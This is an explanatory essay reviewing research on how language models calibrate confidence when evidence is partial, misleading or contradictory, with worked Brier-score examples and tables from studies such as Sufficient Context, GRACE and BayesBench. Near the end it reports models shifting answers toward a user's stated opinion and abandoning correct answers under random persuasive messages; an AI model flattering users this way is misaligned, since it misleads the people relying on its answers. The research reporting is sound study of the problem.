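One MedQA case involves a newborn with Hirschsprung disease. Qwen3.5-9B got the diagnosis right 20% of the time from the history alone, 40% with an X-ray, and every time once it also had the biopsy. Before training, its confidence was at least 0.96 at every stage. After training, it was 0.50, 0.51 and 0.97. The trained model's confidence rose sharply with the biopsy, the decisive test, but was still too high without it and hardly changed with the X-ray.

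Training on varied evidence matters. Another copy of Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the same number of steps but only on complete evidence, had a change correlation of 0.53 on MuSiQue, compared with 0.67 for SuffiCE. It had learned something about hard questions, but its training included no examples with missing evidence.

Training with SuffiCE carried over only partly to new questions. After training on MedQA, Qwen3.5-9B ranked the MIMIC states better, but its Brier score on them worsened from 0.124 to 0.167 because it was too cautious. A food-ordering company would probably need success rates from its own users to get the level of confidence right. The test sets were also small, with 60 to 80 problems each, and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning.

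### Does confidence rise with information or with length?

A model could look sensitive to evidence just by becoming more confident with every turn, because longer conversations usually contain more information. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with guessing games. One language model, the Hinter, has a secret object or city and gives a hint each turn. Another, the Guesser, makes a guess and judges whether any other answer still fits the hints. The game ends when the guess is right and the Guesser judges that no other answer fits. The researchers discard games that never reach this point and replay the rest to the models being tested. In one game, the hints are that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia, and the answer is Bogor in Indonesia.

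One of the two measures, InfoECE, is a version of expected calibration error. It sorts replies into bins by how far the conversation has progressed (i/L for turn i of L) instead of by stated confidence, and weights all bins equally.

Kendall's tau measures how consistently confidence rises over a conversation. For each pair of turns, the tester adds 1 if confidence is higher at the later turn and subtracts 1 if it is lower, then divides the total by the number of pairs. If confidence over four turns is 30%, 50%, 40% and 70%, it rises in five of the six pairs and falls in one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

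A program that knows nothing about cities could get perfect results on both measures if it had the average accuracy at each stage of a game and reported that as its confidence, whatever the hints were. As long as that average rises from turn to turn, the program's InfoECE would be zero and its tau would be 1.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also replace a real hint with one that adds no information, such as "Does the city contain buildings?" "Yes.", which should leave confidence unchanged. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B on the city game, where it guessed correctly on 19% of turns. P(True) is the probability the model gives that its answer is true. P(Sufficient) is the probability it gives that the hints so far show that its answer is the only correct one.

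| Measure of confidence | InfoECE | Tau | Change after an empty hint (points) | Change after a real hint (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 66% | 0.17 | +2.4 | +12.5 |
| Stated number after reasoning | 70% | 0.18 | +0.4 | +10.0 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 57% | 0.03 | +0.8 | +19.9 |
| P(True) | 80% | 0.03 | 0.0 | +7.0 |
| P(Sufficient) | 5% | 0.82 | −11.3 | +13.3 |

P(Sufficient) was by far the best calibrated method here, and its confidence rose most steadily. Its confidence also fell after an empty hint, which Zhang and colleagues count in its favour. That seems too generous, because an empty hint takes no evidence away. Agreement among sampled answers did better on this test, since it barely moved after the empty hint and rose a lot after the real one.

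Other models were less consistent. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same game, P(True) rose by 11.8 points after an empty hint but only 9.7 after a real one. For Qwen2.5-72B, P(Sufficient) fell about as much after an empty hint (11.8 points) as after a real one (13.0). Across all models, methods and both games, real hints caused a statistically significant change in 27 of 40 comparisons and empty hints in 18. The four models date from 2024 and have 7 to 72 billion parameters, so the test is more useful today than the rankings it produced.

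Expecting confidence to rise steadily is also too strict for a single conversation. If a user orders two vegetarian meals and then a steak, the assistant should become less sure of "yes". For a forecaster that updates correctly, more information on average raises confidence in the best answer or leaves it unchanged, but it can lower that confidence in any one case. Tau is fairer in these games because the hints are helpful and every game ends with a right answer.

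A drop in average confidence can hide cases where confidence rises as evidence is lost. *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026) reports a test that gradually masks the part of an image needed to answer a question. Accuracy fell from 64% to 36%, and average confidence fell too. But confidence rose in 44% of the steps, and 92% of the image sequences contained at least one such rise.

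Presentation matters even when the evidence stays the same. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the hints as a short summary, accuracy hardly changed, but Llama 3.1 70B's average P(Sufficient) in the object game fell from 35% to 15%. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of order on 1,050 published medical cases. The model sees one observation at a time and either waits or submits a final diagnosis. Reordering the early observations changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

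### A right guess from too little evidence

Suppose the assistant says "yes" about a user with two vegetarian orders and turns out to be right. For Li and colleagues, its confidence should match how often it is right from records like this one, which is 60%. P(Sufficient) is the probability that the record establishes the answer. Two orders leave "no" possible, so it should be low even when the guess is right. Zhang and colleagues regard that as an advantage, because a lucky guess then isn't mistaken for knowledge.

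Feng and colleagues also judge sufficiency by the evidence. For each medical case, three language models mark the turn at which the observations rule out all but one of ten candidate diagnoses. The researchers keep only cases where all three agree on the turn, and they count any diagnosis before it as premature, even a correct one. When Qwen3.8-27B reasoned first, its rate of premature diagnosis rose from 37% to 94% and its accuracy fell from 73% to 37%. These figures imply that, with reasoning on, at least 30% of its cases ended in a correct but premature diagnosis, which would earn full credit under an accuracy score.

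But most of the premature diagnoses were wrong, so a model that judged its chances well would usually have waited too. When the researchers made models wait for the marked turn, accuracy in the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. The two standards tend to agree when there are many possible answers and a guess is rarely right, but they diverge on yes-or-no questions, where a guess often is.

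*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how often confidence and evidence diverge when a model answers from retrieved documents. A context is sufficient if it contains the information needed for a definitive answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. This label doesn't depend on the reference answer, so a context with a false answer can still be sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro assigned these labels with 93% accuracy on 115 examples that people had labelled.

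Leading models of 2024 gave right answers 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. In some cases the model had learned the answer, or the one fact missing from the documents, in training. In others the question had only two possible answers, so a guess could be right. An assistant that declined whenever the context was insufficient would give none of these right answers. But context also made models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and all the models often gave wrong answers when the context was insufficient and they should have abstained.

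The two standards can also differ when the evidence is complete. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) collects 243 trivia questions whose clues run from hard to easy. Each sentence of clues points to only one answer, so the first sentence is already sufficient evidence. Yet GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less than 50% accurate until at least 90% of the clues had been revealed. A model that based its confidence only on whether the clues were sufficient would report near certainty from the first sentence and usually be wrong.

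P(Sufficient) did not stay at 100% on these questions. A constant 100% would have given Llama 3.1 70B an InfoECE of about 52%, but the actual figure was 12%. The model's reply probably reflected whether it could work out the answer, not only whether the clues determined it.

*GRACE* also compares models with people. In live matches, 17 teams of experienced trivia players competed against models to interrupt questions with the right answer. Sung and colleagues surveyed 15 players, who guessed after every clue and said whether they would have buzzed. For most of each question, people would buzz more than 50% of the time when their guess was right, while models would buzz less than 45% of the time. People were also typically less likely to buzz when they were wrong.

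The researchers chose each model's confidence threshold for buzzing, using games with easier questions, so the 45% partly reflects that choice. But a lower threshold would have made the models buzz more often on both right and wrong guesses, so it couldn't have closed both gaps. People therefore seem to have been better at telling their right guesses from their wrong ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to models, because the question writers looked for clues that made GPT-3.5 confident and wrong. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

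Sung and colleagues also propose CalScore, which multiplies a model's confidence by +1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, and gives more weight to clues from which few people could answer. On each clue, a model with probability p of being right gains an average of (2p − 1) times its stated confidence. It therefore maximizes its expected score by stating 100% confidence whenever p is above one half and 0% whenever p is below. Absolute loss has the same fault, so the buzzing rates are better evidence than CalScore.

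When the grader has only a gold label, the chance of being right is a better target for confidence than the sufficiency of the evidence. Suppose "yes" has a 60% chance of being right, but the assistant reports 5% because two orders establish almost nothing. Its expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.9025 + 0.4 × 0.0025 = 0.54, compared with 0.24 if it reports 60%. A test that scored sufficiency this way would penalize the assistant for knowing which answer is more likely.

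Sufficiency is still worth reporting separately. Someone who has to justify a diagnosis, or decide whether to order another test, needs to know what the evidence rules out. Joren and colleagues combined a sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. For the same share of questions answered, this was usually more accurate than using confidence alone. For Gemma 27B, accuracy rose by over 10% on one set of questions at the most selective settings, but the label didn't help on another set.

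A small pilot suggests that models may say they need more information yet still be overconfident in their answers. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, gave GPT-4.1 nano invented cases that could be either Alzheimer-type decline or depression. When the evidence was balanced, the model always said that it needed more information, but it reported about 70% confidence in its chosen diagnosis, when 50% would have been appropriate. Removing information lowered its confidence only to 64%.

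Neither standard requires confidence to shrink in proportion to the amount of evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) criticises a model because its confidence hardly changed when it saw 6 frames of a video instead of 18. But with 6 frames, the model answered fewer questions at any confidence threshold and was wrong about as often as with 18. If the missing frames rarely mattered, a model whose confidence matched its chance of being right would behave in roughly this way.

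### Weak evidence and newer models

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on mostly weak evidence. Each question states a biological hypothesis, for example that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, such as tests of the same drug in other cells, but not the result of the experiment that settles the question. It then gives the probability that the hypothesis is true.

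Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well (AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737). But their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering "50%", mainly because their probabilities were too low.

The models seem underconfident in general, but the test's design may be part of the reason. The researchers balanced the questions so that half of the hypotheses are true. In two of the three data sources, only about one measurement in ten is positive, so a model that started from realistic rates would seem underconfident. Telling the models to start from a 50% chance improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

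Igoe and colleagues also measured how far each new result moved a model's probability, whatever its starting point. They convert probabilities to odds, so a move from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four. They then compare the size of the updates with how much the odds of the hypothesis being true actually differ after updates of that size. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means they are too large. At a slope of 0.41, for example, the move from 50% to 80% should have stopped at about 64%.

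Every model had a slope below 1. The two frontier models fell between untrained Qwen3-30B (0.13) and its best trained version (0.89). They therefore gave probabilities that were too low overall but still reacted too strongly to individual results. Random variation between replies somewhat exaggerates the overreaction, because the researchers sampled only one reply at each step.

They trained versions of Qwen3-30B on proper scores, and all of them had better Brier scores than the frontier models. The version with the best Brier score, 0.177, had a slope of only 0.41, while another with a slightly worse score, 0.193, had a slope of 0.89. Random variation can't explain the 0.41, because that version always gives the same output for the same input. A model can therefore have a good Brier score across many histories while giving each new piece of evidence more than twice the weight it deserves.

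## What should score well when the evidence contradicts itself or misleads?

A model that gives its evidence the right weight should score well, even when the evidence points to the wrong answer. A score based on a gold label can't ensure this in a single case, because it compares the reply only with the outcome. Suppose a user has ordered two vegetarian meals and the assistant says the user is 60% likely to be vegetarian, but the user eats meat. The assistant has read the record correctly, yet it scores worse than one that ignored the record.

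The table gives Brier losses for 100 such users, 60 of whom are vegetarian.

| Stated chance of "yes" | Loss for each of the 60 vegetarians | Loss for each of the 40 others | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The honest report scores best over all 100 users, but for the 40 whose orders are misleading, it scores worst and the contrarian "10%" scores nearly perfectly.

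This works only if the test's users come from the population to which the 60% figure applies. If the test included only users from the remaining 40%, an assistant that always concluded the opposite of what the record suggested would score best.

### Selecting cases by their outcome

Even mild selection can change which answer scores better. If a tester drops 12 of the 60 vegetarians and keeps everyone else, the honest answer of 60% has a total loss of 48 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36 = 22.08, while answering 50% every time has a total loss of 22.

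*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in economics and weather forecasting. After a crash or a storm, people ask who predicted it. If they judge forecasters only on disasters, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict disaster every time.

Their simulation has three forecasters. The informed forecaster knows a signal that partly determines the outcome, the second knows only the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to the informed forecaster's forecast. Over all outcomes, their mean squared errors are 0.67, 0.99 and 6.96, respectively. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, they are 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61, so the extremist looks best. When the signal is strong enough, the informed forecaster wins even on the extreme outcomes. Scoring only selected outcomes therefore does the most harm when the evidence is weak, as it is in a sparse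 conversation history.

In general, a proper score stops being proper if the tester multiplies it by a weight that depends on the outcome. The forecaster then does best by multiplying its probability for each outcome by that outcome's weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the tester keeps all the non-vegetarians but only a share k of the vegetarians, a forecaster that puts the probability of "vegetarian" at 60% does best by reporting 0.6k/(0.6k + 0.4). At k = 0.8 this is 54.5%, which is closer to 50% than to 60%.

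Lerch and colleagues point out that selecting cases by the forecast is safe, and so is selecting them by the evidence. A tester can keep only the users with two vegetarian orders, because 60% of them are still vegetarian. Lerch and colleagues also recommend weighted scores that emphasise outcomes such as high inflation and remain proper. These scores add nothing on a yes-or-no question. For example, the censored likelihood score becomes the ordinary logarithmic loss if the tester gives full weight to "no" and none to "yes".

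Setiawan's test shows how hard it is to say what a model should do with a misleading passage. One passage is altered to support a false answer, and the other four contain no answer, so nothing in the context contradicts it. Setiawan counts any answer as a failure, including the 4.3% of answers that were right despite the altered passage. But without passages, the models could answer only 12% of these questions correctly. For most of the rest, they had little basis for telling the false passage from a true one.

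A model can abstain on questions with misleading passages by treating all passages as unreliable, but then it also abstains on many questions with good passages. One procedure compared the model's answer from the passages with its answer from memory and abstained if the two conflicted. Compared with an instruction to abstain when the context was insufficient, it cut the share of questions that the models answered from 41.6% to 13.3% when the passages were misleading, and from 79.3% to 33.4% when they were good. The procedure looks like a large improvement if only the misleading questions are scored, but whether it is one in practice depends on how often passages mislead.

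### Keeping the natural proportions

The most direct remedy is to include misleading cases as often as they occur in use. *Don't Pick a Winner* shows how much the proportion matters. Its test asks questions about a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and sometimes replaces the relevant fact with a false one. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If a share π of the contexts are right, a method with a fixed policy has an expected score of

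π × (score on right contexts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong contexts).

With one Qwen model, methods that mostly followed the context scored between 64 and 72 when the context was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. A method that relied more on the model's memory scored 40 when the context was right and −8 when it was wrong. The two approaches would have equal average scores if between 60% and 73% of the contexts were right, depending on which context-following method is compared. The memory-based method would therefore score better on a test where half the contexts were false, and the others would score better if only a tenth were.

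The right proportion for a given application is hard to find. Setiawan cites an estimate that about 25% of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information, and *Don't Pick a Winner* cites an estimate that 57% of web queries retrieve contradicting paragraphs. Neither figure measures how often the evidence as a whole favours a wrong answer.

*Don't Pick a Winner* therefore proposes a system that takes the share of correct contexts as an input. When given the true share, the system beat the best existing method by up to 26 points, though the advantage disappeared on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. A test designer could similarly tell the model that, for example, 80% of the passages are accurate. The model needs this information to choose well, just as it needs the penalty in an open rubric.

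Many psychology experiments had found that people were overconfident about general knowledge, but Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that people judge their knowledge well if the questions are a representative sample of what they know about. In one example, a person guesses which of two German cities is larger from whether each has a football team in the top division. When only one city had a team, that city was larger in 91% of pairs. Someone who reports 91% confidence is calibrated over all such pairs, but will look overconfident on a quiz with a disproportionate share of pairs in which the smaller city has the team.

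Question selection doesn't explain all overconfidence, in people or in models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence varied between question sets, but also that it grew when the researchers made a task harder by narrowing the margin within which an answer counted as right. Narrowing the margin doesn't favour misleading questions, yet the models' confidence didn't fall as much as their accuracy.

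One drawback of using natural proportions is that a test will contain few misleading cases when misleading evidence is rare. If one in a hundred users who claim to be vegetarian isn't, a test with 1,000 users who make that claim contains only ten misleading cases. The tester can include more of these cases and give each less weight in the average, but must still estimate how common they are.

### Pairing misleading evidence with accurate evidence

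A tester who doesn't know how often such orders mislead can pair each user whose two vegetarian orders are misleading with one whose orders are not. Because the two records look the same, an assistant can't gain by assuming the evidence points the wrong way. Over such a pair, the average Brier loss is 0.41 for an answer of "10%", 0.45 for "95%", and 0.26 for the honest "60%".

But "50%" does slightly better, at 0.25, because the pairing makes half the users vegetarian. A test with equal numbers from the two groups still rewards ignoring weak evidence, though far less than a test with only misleading cases would. To correct this, the tester can average each group's scores separately and weight the averages 60 to 40.

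*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) uses a version of this design with 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question comes with two web pages, one supporting the right answer and one contradicting it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered with no page, with each page alone, and with both pages in each order. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Pages shown | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
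|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| Correct page | 92% | 0.068 | 0.057 |
| Incorrect page | 43% | 0.474 | 0.456 |
| Both, correct page first | 83% | 0.134 | 0.084 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71% | 0.230 | 0.168 |

With equal numbers of correct and incorrect pages, the average Brier score for a single page is 0.271. That is worse than the models did without any page, and slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always reporting 50%. A single page would improve on no page only if more than 78% of the pages were correct. The separate rows let readers repeat this calculation with whatever proportion of correct pages fits their own sources.

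The study also gives reason for caution about methods developed on misleading cases. Han and colleagues trained a detector to predict which confident answers were wrong. Trained and tested on questions with only the incorrect page, it had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.48 for the model's own confidence. A version trained on other conditions scored 0.46. Because every page in the first detector's training examples was false, it may have learned partly to distrust confident answers that agreed with the page, which would be the right policy only where false pages are the norm.

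### What to believe when two sources disagree

Contradictory evidence gives a model a visible reason for doubt, but how much doubt depends on the sources. Suppose one source supports "yes" and is right with probability a, and another supports "no" and is right with probability b. If they make errors independently, Bayes' rule gives

odds of "yes" = prior odds × a/(1 − a) × (1 − b)/b.

When "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, two opposing sources that are each 80% reliable cancel out. The odds of "yes" are 4 × 1/4 = 1, or a 50% chance. If the source for "no" is only 60% reliable, the odds of "yes" are 4 × 2/3 = 2.67, or a 73% chance. The table also gives the best reply when a wrong answer loses 1 or 3 points and an abstention scores zero.

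| Prior chance of "yes" | Reliability of source for "yes" | Reliability of source for "no" | Resulting chance of "yes" | Best reply at L = 1 | Best reply at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% | Answering and abstaining tie | Abstain |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 73% | "Yes" | Abstain |
| 50% | 95% | 60% | 93% | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| 60% | 80% | 80% | 60% | "Yes" | Abstain |

A contradiction doesn't always justify abstention, or even much doubt. When two equally reliable sources disagree, the model should return to the probability it assigned before consulting them, which need not be 50%.

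Abstention can also discard information when there are many possible answers. Suppose a question has ten options, two sources that are each right 80% of the time pick different ones, and a source that errs is equally likely to pick any wrong option. Each of the two picks then has a 45% chance of being right. A model that answers "I don't know" omits the useful fact that the answer is 90% likely to be one of those two.

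The calculation also assumes that the sources are independent. If four sources with 60% reliability support "yes" and one with 80% reliability supports "no", the odds of "yes" are 1.5⁴/4 = 1.27, which makes "yes" 56% likely. If the four copied from each other, they count as one source and "yes" is only 27% likely. In a conversation history, both statements may also have been true when the user made them, because the user's diet has changed.

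The order of the sources shouldn't affect a model's answer if neither source is more recent or more reliable. In Han and colleagues' tests, reversing the order of the same two pages changed between 11% and 25% of answers, depending on the model. Every model was more accurate when the correct page came first. Averaged over both orders, the Brier score with two conflicting pages was 0.182, so the models would have done better to ignore both pages and answer from memory.

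Methods that only detect disagreement can't solve this problem, because they don't indicate which side to trust. *Don't Pick a Winner* examines one such method, AdaCAD, which measures how far a document changes the model's predictions and amplifies the document's influence by that amount. When the document was false, this measure was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On questions the model could answer correctly from memory, it gave wrong answers from 70% of the false documents with AdaCAD and 20% without it.

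Some tests also leave out source reliability. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting documents, treats all documents equally, so it doesn't distinguish a conflict between two good sources from one between a medical journal and a conspiracy website. Its developers acknowledge this limitation. *AGM-Bench* tests models against the classical rules of belief revision, a branch of logic. One rule, Success, requires a reasoner to accept new information. That makes sense if the information is known to be true, but when both sources are fallible, the newer information may deserve less weight.

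### Evidence with visible signs of unreliability

A fairer test of misleading evidence can include a sign that the evidence may be unreliable. For example, the two vegetarian orders might come with a note that a flatmate also uses the account. The note gives the assistant a reason to lower its confidence, so the tester can fairly mark it down if it doesn't.

A stated accuracy is the clearest sign of how far to trust a source. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model chose between two latitudes for a city and then received advice, supposedly from another model. The prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The adviser didn't exist, but the researchers could still calculate how far the advice should move an ideal reasoner who believed the prompt.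 For example, if a model is 75% sure of one latitude and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other, the odds in favour of the model's answer fall from 3 to 3 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.29. The model should keep its answer, with 56% confidence.

The models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answers, compared with advice that agreed. They also kept their answers more often when they could see them. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the prompt hid its first answer and in 13.1% when the prompt displayed it, although displaying the answer adds no evidence about the city. A model can therefore change its answer too often in some cases and too rarely in others, and these errors could offset each other in an overall rate of changed answers, making that rate look appropriate.

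Most real sources don't come with a stated accuracy. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use by giving models equally plausible conflicting facts and varying only the source, such as a government, a newspaper or a social media user. This isolates the model's preferences between sources, but whether those preferences are justified depends on how reliable the sources are.

Test cases still need to be representative when the evidence contains visible signs that it may be unreliable. If every user with a note about a flatmate on their account eats meat, the assistant can get a perfect score by answering "no" whenever it sees the note. Some of the users with the note have to be vegetarian.

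A test like this also misses errors that leave no sign. The best response to those is to trust all evidence of the same kind slightly less. If 5% of accounts have a second user who never appears in the record, the assistant should be a little less sure about every account. Only a test in which such errors are as common as in real use can show whether the assistant lowers its confidence by the right amount.

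### Scoring against a calculated probability

A tester who can calculate the right probability from the evidence doesn't need the outcome. If the right probability is p and the assistant reports q, the tester can use (q − p)² as the loss. This is the part of the expected Brier score that depends on the report. If the right probability after two vegetarian orders is 60%, then "60%" has a loss of 0, "50%" a loss of 0.01 and "10%" a loss of 0.25, whether or not the user is vegetarian. Because chance outcomes don't affect the loss, the tester needs far fewer cases and can safely include only users whose orders are misleading.

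*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, against calculated probabilities. In the simplest test, a model saw 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn, and predicted the next flip. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2), which gives 70% after six heads in eight flips. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

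The reference depends on that starting assumption. After a single head it gives 67%, but someone who assumes that most coins are fair would reasonably stay near 50%. The assumption hardly matters after 100 flips, so disagreement with the reference is better evidence of an error late in the sequence than at the beginning.

A second test gave the models one person's ratings of 50 films, without the titles. The models had to infer which of four types of viewer the person was and predict a rating for another film. The researchers measured the distance between each model's probabilities and the calculated probabilities on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

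| Model | Distance for type of viewer | Distance for predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 3 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 53 |

The larger models were better at identifying the type of viewer, but their predicted ratings were further from the reference. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models had only each type's average rating for a film, while the reference used the full distribution of ratings. A small model that spread its probability widely may have come closer to the reference without inferring any more about the viewer.

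Ilanyan and Jain made a similar comparison using two-player poker in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*. They asked Llama 3.1 70B about its opponent's hand 1,084 times and calculated two references, one from the cards alone and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly but reliably closer to the cards-only reference, so it underused the betting. It gave "trash" hands a 17% chance when the reference gave them 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06, so a strong clue moved the model about as much as a weak one.

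The reference for the cards comes from counting combinations, but the one for the betting requires an assumption about how the opponent plays. If the opponent bluffs more often than the researchers assumed, a bet is weaker evidence of a good hand.

### Where the reference comes from outside games

Nobody can calculate the right probability for most questions that people ask. Samanta and colleagues had this problem in their two more realistic tests, which used Reddit disputes and descriptions of medical symptoms. They had only labels for these, such as the most popular verdict on who was at fault. They also checked for consistency, since a model should reach the same verdict on the same facts however the person tells the story. Models that chatted with the person who posted the dispute were less likely to blame that person than models that only read the facts. When the two verdicts differ,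 at least one must be wrong, but the check can't show which.

With enough data, the food-ordering company could count how many users with two vegetarian orders are vegetarian and use that frequency, 60%, as the reference for scoring the assistant. But if the assistant also knows that the restaurant serves no meat, the orders are weaker evidence and it should report less than 60%. The company would then penalise it for using relevant information. An outcome-based score would reward the better-informed report over enough users, so a calculated reference is safer only when it uses all the evidence the model has.

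Some researchers use the model's own probabilities as the reference. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured whether models update their beliefs as those probabilities imply they should. Larger and more capable models were more consistent. This test needs no expert or gold label, but a model can be perfectly consistent and still start from false assumptions. If it assumes people never share accounts, it will draw a coherent but overconfident conclusion from the flatmate's orders.

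*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures the correlation between a model's updates and the ideal ones, and finds that it weakens over long games. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model whose updates were all three times too large could still get a perfect result. The poker study avoids this problem by reporting the size of the updates separately.

### When the user objects

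A user's objection can also contradict the model's earlier answer. How much the model should lower its confidence depends on how much more often users object to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose the model is 80% sure, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. After an objection, the odds that the answer is right fall from 4 to 4 × 0.2/0.6 = 1.33, so the model's confidence should fall to 57%. If users object to every answer, the objection is no evidence and the model should stay at 80%.

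Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the second case in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*. A model answered a factual question, then received a randomly chosen persuasive message urging it to reconsider. The researchers computed expected calibration error separately for each turn. The table shows the calibration error of the models' stated confidence on one set of trivia questions, and the average rise in that error across five confidence measures and three question sets.

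| Model | Error at first turn | Error at second turn | Average rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 42% | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44% | 58% | 9.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26% | 31% | 2.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B changed many more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. This alone can raise calibration error, because accuracy falls while confidence stays the same. But confidence also moved in the wrong direction. Among conversations where Llama's confidence rose after the message, an average of 23.7% had gone from a right answer to a wrong one.

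The researchers then trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity at each turn. For Llama on the trivia questions, the network's calibration error at the second turn was only 2.3%. It worked well on question sets it hadn't trained on, but the persuasive messages were of the same kind. Real users probably object more often when the model is wrong, so a confidence estimate fitted to random objections may give real ones too little weight. A test of this would need to include both informative and uninformative objections.

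*BASIL* (2025) separates evidence from flattery by comparing how far a model's probability moves when an opinion belongs to the user and when the same opinion belongs to a third party. The user's opinion moved it much more. This increased the error relative to Bayes' rule in models that already reacted too strongly to evidence, but sometimes reduced it in models that reacted too weakly. In those cases, a score based only on this error would reward the model for agreeing with the user.

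## How can a hedged answer be marked against a single correct answer?

The scoring methods described so far need either a stated probability or a clear decision to answer or abstain. Many replies contain neither, because models often express doubt in words. A marker with only one gold label must then decide how those words should affect the score.

In an invented example, someone asks which city a company's plant is in, and the gold label is "Lyon". The assistant might reply "Probably Lyon", "Lyon or Dijon", "A city in eastern France", "Lyon, if you mean the older plant" or "Which plant do you mean?" Each reply could be sensible, depending on the documents the assistant has.

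Exact matching accepts only a reply identical to the gold label, so it rejects all five. A search for the word "Lyon" accepts three of them, but it would also accept "anywhere but Lyon".

Many tests of short factual answers instead use a language model to grade replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) wrote a grading template for SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, and many later studies reuse it. Google revised the template for *SimpleQA Verified*. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a more lenient template that accepts any reply that "matches, implies or covers" the gold label. The table shows how the wording of each template seems to apply to the five replies.

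| Reply | Exact matching | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | Lenient template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably Lyon" | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "Lyon or Dijon" | Wrong | Incorrect | Not attempted | Probably correct |
| "A city in eastern France" | Wrong | Not attempted | Not attempted | Correct or incorrect |
| "Lyon, if you mean the older plant" | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
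| "Which plant do you mean?" | Wrong | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted |

"Lyon or Dijon" gets a different grade from each template. The clarifying question never counts as correct, even if the company has two plants and the user didn't say which.

### The SimpleQA template

The grader receives the question, the gold label and the reply. It marks a reply correct if the reply contains everything in the gold label and nothing that contradicts it. It marks a reply incorrect if the reply contradicts the gold label, even tentatively. If the reply neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it, the grader marks it "not attempted".

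The template's examples use a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. An answer of Malia and Sasha is graded "correct" even if the model adds that it would have to double-check. A tentative answer of "James" is graded "incorrect". "Malia" alone is also graded "incorrect", but if the model names Malia and says it is unsure about the other child, the answer is graded "not attempted".

Except in incomplete answers like that one, hedging doesn't change the grade. "Probably Lyon" gets the same grade as "Lyon", whether or not the plant is there. Under this template, a model therefore can't raise its score by adding "probably" to every answer, but it also gets no credit for adding it only when the evidence is thin.

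Lists of candidates are harder to mark fairly. Suppose the documents make Lyon 60% likely and Dijon 35% likely. "Lyon or Dijon" has a 95% chance of including the right city. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the original template gives this reply −1, and the revised one gives it zero because it doesn't commit to either city. "Lyon" alone has an expected score of 0.2, so the model scores better by leaving out Dijon. Google's reason for the rule is that a model shouldn't gain by listing guesses.

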